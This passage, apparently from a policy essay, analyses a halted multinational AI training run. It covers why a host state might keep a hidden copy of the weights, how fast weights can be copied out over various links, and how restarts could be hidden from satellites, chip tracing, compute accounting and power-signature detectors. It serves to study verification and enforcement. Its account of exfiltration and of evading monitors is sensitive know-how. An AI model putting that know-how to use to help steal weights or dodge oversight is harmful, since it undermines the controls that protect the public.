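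Anthropic's promise to keep its models would not normally cover a half-trained model that nobody has used, and it does not mention optimizer states. It could apply if the run were halted during reinforcement learning and Anthropic's staff were already relying on the model for their work. Escrow would be compatible with the promise, but destroying the key shares would break it. If the project hired Anthropic, the contract would therefore have to state whether the founders' decision to destroy a model overrides the promise.

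## Hidden copies and a host country's reasons to keep one

Every backup that helps the partners recover from an accident also gives a host country another chance to keep a hidden copy. The partners can never prove that a host has no hidden copy, but they can influence whether keeping one is worth the risk.

### When a hidden copy pays

Four quantities matter to the host: the chance u that it will use the copy, the copy's value V at that time, the chance d that its partners discover it, and the penalty P that follows. Keeping a copy pays if

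u × V > d × P

Suppose the nine-country run, halted after 60 of its 100 days, would have cost $10 billion in full. This figure and the probabilities below are illustrative, and the other dollar amounts scale with the cost of the run. Keeping a copy would save the United States, as host, the $6 billion needed to repeat the first 60% of the training. If it sees a 30% chance of using the copy soon after the halt, its expected gain is $1.8 billion. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed $18 billion if the chance of discovery were 10%, or $3.6 billion if the chance were 50%.

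However, a copy on a drive leaves almost no trace, whereas finishing the run takes thousands of chips. Suppose the partners have a 2% chance of finding a stored copy and a 50% chance of noticing a restart, and the penalty for either is $20 billion. A restart would then cost the United States $10 billion on average and save it $6 billion, so it would not restart the run. But storing the copy would cost it only $0.4 billion on average. If there is a 10% chance that the agreement soon collapses and the United States can use the copy without penalty, the copy is worth $0.6 billion as insurance, so the United States would keep it. Better detection of training therefore discourages a host from using a copy much more than from keeping one.

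The partners must also be able and willing to impose the penalty. Two of the founders in MacAskill's proposal, the Netherlands and South Korea, have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two of the three producers of the fast memory in AI chips, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how concentrated this supply chain is. Cutting off exports would hurt the American AI industry, but it would also hurt the two exporters, and the United States could threaten to withdraw its military protection. If the United States sees only a 25% chance that its partners would impose a $20 billion penalty, the expected penalty is $5 billion. The founders could make the threat more credible by having every host place a deposit abroad before the run starts.

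### How quickly the copy loses value

As training gets cheaper, the host can repeat the lost 60% for less, so its copy saves it less money. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. In September 2026, Epoch AI also estimated that the cost of using models to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, but that figure doesn't cover the cost of training them.

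That range is wide because the data are poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a factor of 2 to 6, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3 to 4. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses only the models that reached each capability level with the least computation so far. Chips are improving too, and according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023.

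The table combines this improvement in chips with four possible rates of progress in training methods.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Value of the copy after one year | After two years | When a new run costs less than finishing the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $2.0 billion | $680 million | 16 months |
| 4-fold | $1.0 billion | $170 million | 8 months |
| 10-fold | $400 million | $27 million | 5 months |
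| 50-fold | $81 million | $1 million | 3 months |

The middle columns show the case where better methods speed up the remaining 40% of the old run as much as they speed up a new run. The last column shows the case where they do not help the old run at all. The copy then becomes worthless once methods improve more than 2.5-fold, because a new run would need less than 40% of the original computation. The real effect is probably between these two cases, because better data would help a partly trained model but a better architecture would not.

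A successful worldwide halt would slow this decline. Epoch AI thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, some of which other models produce, and from methods that save more when runs are larger. Both sources would shrink if nobody trained larger models. MIRI's proposed treaty would also restrict the research itself, and the more effective such a treaty is, the longer a hidden copy stays valuable.

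### What the money leaves out

With a copy, the United States could finish the run on its half of the machines in 80 days, instead of the 200 days it would need to repeat the run. If the finished model could speed up AI research, that 120-day lead might be worth far more than $6 billion.

The host may also want to use the model as it is. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The trillion-weight model would fit on 11 of the project's chips, and a host could use it for hacking or AI research the day after the halt. This would not count as a unilateral restart, because nobody would be training the model, and partners looking for large computations would not notice it. Barnett warns that just running models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress. A model halted during pretraining may be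 too unpolished for that, but one halted late in reinforcement learning could be quite capable.

A host may also keep a copy because it fears that a partner has one. Suppose the United States would pay $50 billion to avoid being the only party without the model, and sees a 10% chance that another founder has kept a copy. This adds $5 billion to the original $1.8 billion expected gain from keeping its own. The other founders can reason the same way about the United States, and no inspection can show that a copy doesn't exist.

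The founders can still reduce the harm from misjudging each other. A founder with a sixteenth of the machines would need 640 days to finish the run, so its copy threatens the United States mainly if that founder passes the model to a country with more chips. The agreement could promise all founders access to the copy in escrow if a retained copy is discovered, so that those without a secret copy would not fall as far behind. But if the partners halted the run because the model was dangerous, this rule would spread the model further after a leak.

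### Whether destruction removes the reason to seize

If the partners destroy the model whenever a host seizes its data centre, the host would seem to have nothing to gain from a seizure. The argument needs five premises:

1. The host has no copy already.
2. It wants the model rather than the machines.
3. The partners can destroy the model before the host copies it.
4. The host believes they will do so.
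5. It responds by giving up the idea, not by acting sooner.

*The host may have a copy already.* Barnett notes that ordinary training creates copies of a model on many chips and in many checkpoints, and that developers can extract weights from their own secure hardware much more easily than outsiders can. If the host has a copy, destroying the known copies leaves it as the only country with the model. One reply is that an early copy is worth less. A copy from day 30 saves only $3 billion of the $6 billion, so preventing copying in the final weeks still reduces how much the host could save.

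*The host may want the machines.* Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists specialised chips among the assets that make AI data centres a target, alongside software, training data and weights. Chips also hold their value better than a half-trained model. At the current rate of improvement, replacing them costs about a third less after a year, whereas a copy of the model loses 93% of its value if training methods improve tenfold. Expiring licences would reduce this motive by making seized chips useless. The United States has far more AI chips outside the project than in it, so it would have less reason to seize the machines than a smaller host would.

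*Destruction may come too late.* A host that controls the building can start copying as soon as its people arrive, and copying over a fast connection takes only minutes. Cutting the power keeps the host from copying whatever is in the chips' memory, but the partners have to cut it from abroad or build a trigger the host cannot disable.

*The partners may hesitate to destroy the model.* They would lose 60 days of training too, and after a seizure they might prefer to negotiate. An automatic trigger would remove that choice, but a cut cable could set it off. The founders can avoid losing the model this way by having the trigger erase only the readable copies, while encrypted checkpoints survive abroad. The host would believe this threat because the partners would lose little if it were triggered.

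*The host may act before a halt.* Suppose the host has decided to seize the model at some point and expects it to be destroyed if the partners halt first. On day 50, a copy would save $5 billion. Waiting another day would add $100 million but risk losing the whole amount, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a halt that day is below 2%. The chance is probably that low on a normal day, but it might be 20% after an alarming test result, and the host would then want to seize the model before the founders vote.

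The founders can respond by halting first and debating afterwards, so that the host has no warning. They can also give the host a reason to wait. If it sees a 50% chance that the founders will eventually release a locked model, it expects to lose half as much from a halt, and waiting is its better option as long as the daily chance of a halt is below 4%. This is another argument for locking the encrypted checkpoints instead of destroying them immediately.

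The threat of destruction does little against a host that prepared to cheat from the start. It works best against a host that never planned to, such as one whose new government decides only after the halt that it wants the model.

### Access through the courts

A host can also take over a data centre by court order. Brookings notes that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' laws may not match American interests. Brookings is writing about American data centres abroad, but the United States could use the same powers to order the operator of the project's American site to hand over a checkpoint.

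Such powers can reach beyond a country's borders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a state can claim authority over a data centre under the *territorial principle*, which covers what happens on its soil, or the *nationality principle*, which covers its own companies wherever they work. Both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to provide data stored abroad.

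Richardson and colleagues examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects that reportedly involve AI, the American share of investment was 56%. The figures are rough because the data end in 2024 and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment. If an American company ran the project's site in Japan, the American and Japanese governments could both give it orders. Placing half of the machines outside the United States would then protect the other founders less than it appears to.

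Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim alone does not give a government control. Control also depends on whether the government can enforce its claim, whether the company cooperates and what international agreements provide. The founders could hire a local operator for each foreign site and write into the treaty that national courts have no power over the project's data. A government could still ignore that clause, but it would have to break the treaty openly. Even then, encryption would protect the model, because a company that cannot decrypt a checkpoint cannot hand over a readable copy.

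### How long copying takes

The time to copy a file over a network is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. A byte has eight bits, so the 2 TB of weights come to 16 trillion bits.

| Speed of the connection | Weights (2 TB) | Full checkpoint (14 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 2.7 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
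| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 130 days |

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls copying such files trivial for someone with unthrottled access, so an obvious defence is to limit how fast data can leave the site. Text takes up far less space than weights. A site sending out 10,000 tokens per second at 4 bytes each needs only 0.32 megabits per second, and at that speed the weights would take 19 months to copy out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using this difference to control what chips can do. In its example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the outside, which is enough for sending text but not for exchanging training updates.

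The nine-country run could not work under such a limit, because its sites must exchange 1.6 to 8 gigabits per second even with the methods that reduce traffic most. At those speeds, the weights could cross a border in 33 minutes to 2.8 hours. The partners would therefore need fast lines that run only between protected machines at approved sites, and a separate slow connection for everything else. Limiting the slow connection to 0.3 megabits per second would let out at most 194 GB in 60 days, about a tenth of the weights.

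Monitoring can tighten a limit further. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a design in which all traffic passes through a device that records a fingerprint of it. The verifier picks outputs at random and asks the operator to show that an approved computation would have produced them. The better this computation predicts each token, the less hidden information the token can carry. By the standard measure, a token predicted with 99% probability carries 0.0145 bits of unexplained information. At 10,000 tokens per second, that adds up to 145 bits per second, and sending out the weights would take about 3,500 years.

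This design suits a finished model that answers questions. During training, the traffic consists of updates to the weights, which are much bulkier than answers and harder to reproduce exactly. After a halt, monitoring becomes easy again because an idle site does not need to send large amounts of data.

Network limits do not stop people from carrying copies out of the building, so the partners also need to control drives and visitors. After the Edward Snowden leaks, the US National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks, according to AI Frontiers. At a shared site, the two should come from different countries. Like drive inspections, these controls have to start on the first day of training.

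### Detecting a restart

If a copy gets out, the partners can still try to detect the computation that a restart requires. In a project with 100,000 chips, finishing the halted run takes 40 days, or 4 million chip-days, and repeating the whole run from the start takes 10 million. Training the halted model on another 21.6 billion tokens, a thousandth of the original data, takes only 10,000 chip-days.

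The table shows how long this would take at a secret site with 5,000 chips, and how much of the largest known AI data centre's capacity it would use over 90 days. That data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. The estimates assume that each of the project's chips does the work of 2.5 H100s.

| What the host does | Time on 5,000 secret chips | Share of Colossus 2 over 90 days |
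|---|---|---|
| Trains the halted model briefly | 2 days | 0.02% |
| Finishes the halted run | 800 days | 7% |
| Repeats the run from scratch | 2,000 days | 19% |

*Secret data centres.* Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. If each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 10 megawatts can power about 5,000 of the project's chips. A retained copy would save the host more than three years at such a site, though the result would probably be out of date by the time training finished. A host with ten such sites could finish the run in 80 days if it could connect them well enough.

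Tracing the chips may work better than searching for buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours this approach because few companies make advanced chips and a host can spread training over many buildings. But existing records have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to China or to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, have no known owner, and ten secret sites would need only 50,000 chips in total.

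Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require less computation. A copy kept from day 60 cuts the required computation by 60%.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) deals with a host that spreads training over many tiny sites. MIRI's treaty would require governments to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. MIRI now wants to require registration for clusters with more than 1,280 GB of memory as well, which would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model and require five times as many sites. An operation with tens of thousands of sites would need technicians to visit each one, and any technician might report it. Under the memory limit, the halted model's 2 TB of weights would not fit in an unregistered cluster, although a version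 stored at half the precision would.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a secret underwater training run with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. The main obstacle is maintenance, which would be much easier at an underground site. If a cluster of that size fails every 18 minutes, a full 100-day run would be interrupted 8,000 times. Resuming from a retained copy with 40 days left would reduce that to 3,200, making a hidden site more practical.

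*Known data centres.* The United States may not need a secret site. Colossus 2 has about six times the capacity of the whole project. If training speed grew in proportion, it could finish the halted run from a retained copy in about a week or repeat the run from scratch in 17 days, so the copy would save only ten days. Locking or destroying the checkpoints therefore does little to slow a government willing to take over its country's largest private data centres, unless the partners can monitor or restrict those too.

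*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one way to monitor them, called *compute accounting*. The operator logs what its chips do, and inspectors check parts of the log by rerunning the work. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. At Colossus 2, inspectors would have to account for more than 93% of the chip-hours in a 90-day period to rule out that someone had finished the halted run there. To rule out a short course of further training, they would have to account for over 99.98%, which seems hopeless.

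A power meter outside the operator's control could provide a separate check. Training makes a data centre's power use rise and fall, because the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the software detected at least 96% of runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate, which would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. Over a full day, a stricter setting detected at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise, with a 0.1% false alarm rate.

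The disguise also makes training less efficient. In small experiments, Kimpson and colleagues found that an operator needed 93 to 267% more computation to get the same result. If this held for the halted run, the United States would need 154 to 294 days, instead of 80, to finish it on its half of the machines.

These results are promising but come from simulated power data. Other computing work with a regular rhythm can also trigger the alarm. The simulated runs took about one second per training step, while the nine-country run takes 20, so the partners would have to adapt the method and test it on real data centres.

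Baker and colleagues recommend combining whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence with three technical methods: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors such as power meters. If the six methods were independent and each had a 30% chance of catching a restart, together they would have an 88% chance. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheating state could get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that serious efforts could make AI work in data centres verifiable within a few years. This would require special monitoring hardware in each data centre and a jointly verified site for checking the results confidentially.

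### Breakout time and open models

Detection helps only if it leaves the partners enough time to respond. In September 2026, an advocate of pausing AI based a proposal on this idea. It was modelled on the Iran nuclear agreement, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The proposal would limit AI by breakout time, the time a violator would need to develop an AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons.

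The author wants a breakout time of at least two to three years, because estimates of AI progress are so uncertain that an estimated three years might turn out to be one. The limit would change over time. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge could order the destruction of the strongest permitted models or reduce the number of chips anyone may hold. Stronger models and fewer chips might give the same breakout time as weaker models and more chips.

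The author estimates that AI is one to two years from full self-improvement, so current models already leave too little time. The proposal therefore calls for destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The author does not think GPT-6 can improve itself without human help, but expects it to speed up research toward AI that can. Freezing AI at its present level would let anyone who broke the agreement use GPT-6 for that research.

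The proposal's main limitation, as its author acknowledges, is that anyone can download *open-weight models*, whose developers have published the weights. Destroying the leading closed models would set everyone back only to the level of the best open one, which the author estimated was six to eight months behind.

If regaining six to eight months of progress takes just as long, destroying the closed models would raise the author's estimate from 12–24 months to 18–32 months. If the gap shrank to three months, the estimate would be 15–27 months. Neither range reliably meets the target of 24–36 months, and developers could probably regain the progress faster than they first made it. Most of the extra time would have to come from limits on chips.

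The partners can compare the breakout time for the halted run with the time they need to notice a restart and agree on a response. If they need six months, they barely have enough time when the United States has no copy and must repeat the run on its half of the project's machines, which takes 200 days. With a copy, the United States needs only 80 days, which is far too short for the partners to respond. If the United States can use Colossus 2, the partners have only 17 days even if every copy is destroyed.

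Open models also limit what a retained copy is worth. If the halted model is no better than one that anyone can download, the host gains little by hiding a copy. If it matches the best closed models and open ones are six months behind, the host's advantage over everyone else lasts about six months, unless the host trains the model further. A copy is worth the most if the shared project was well ahead of the rest of the world when it was halted. The partners are also most likely to want a halt in that situation, because nobody has yet had the chance to learn what such a model can do.
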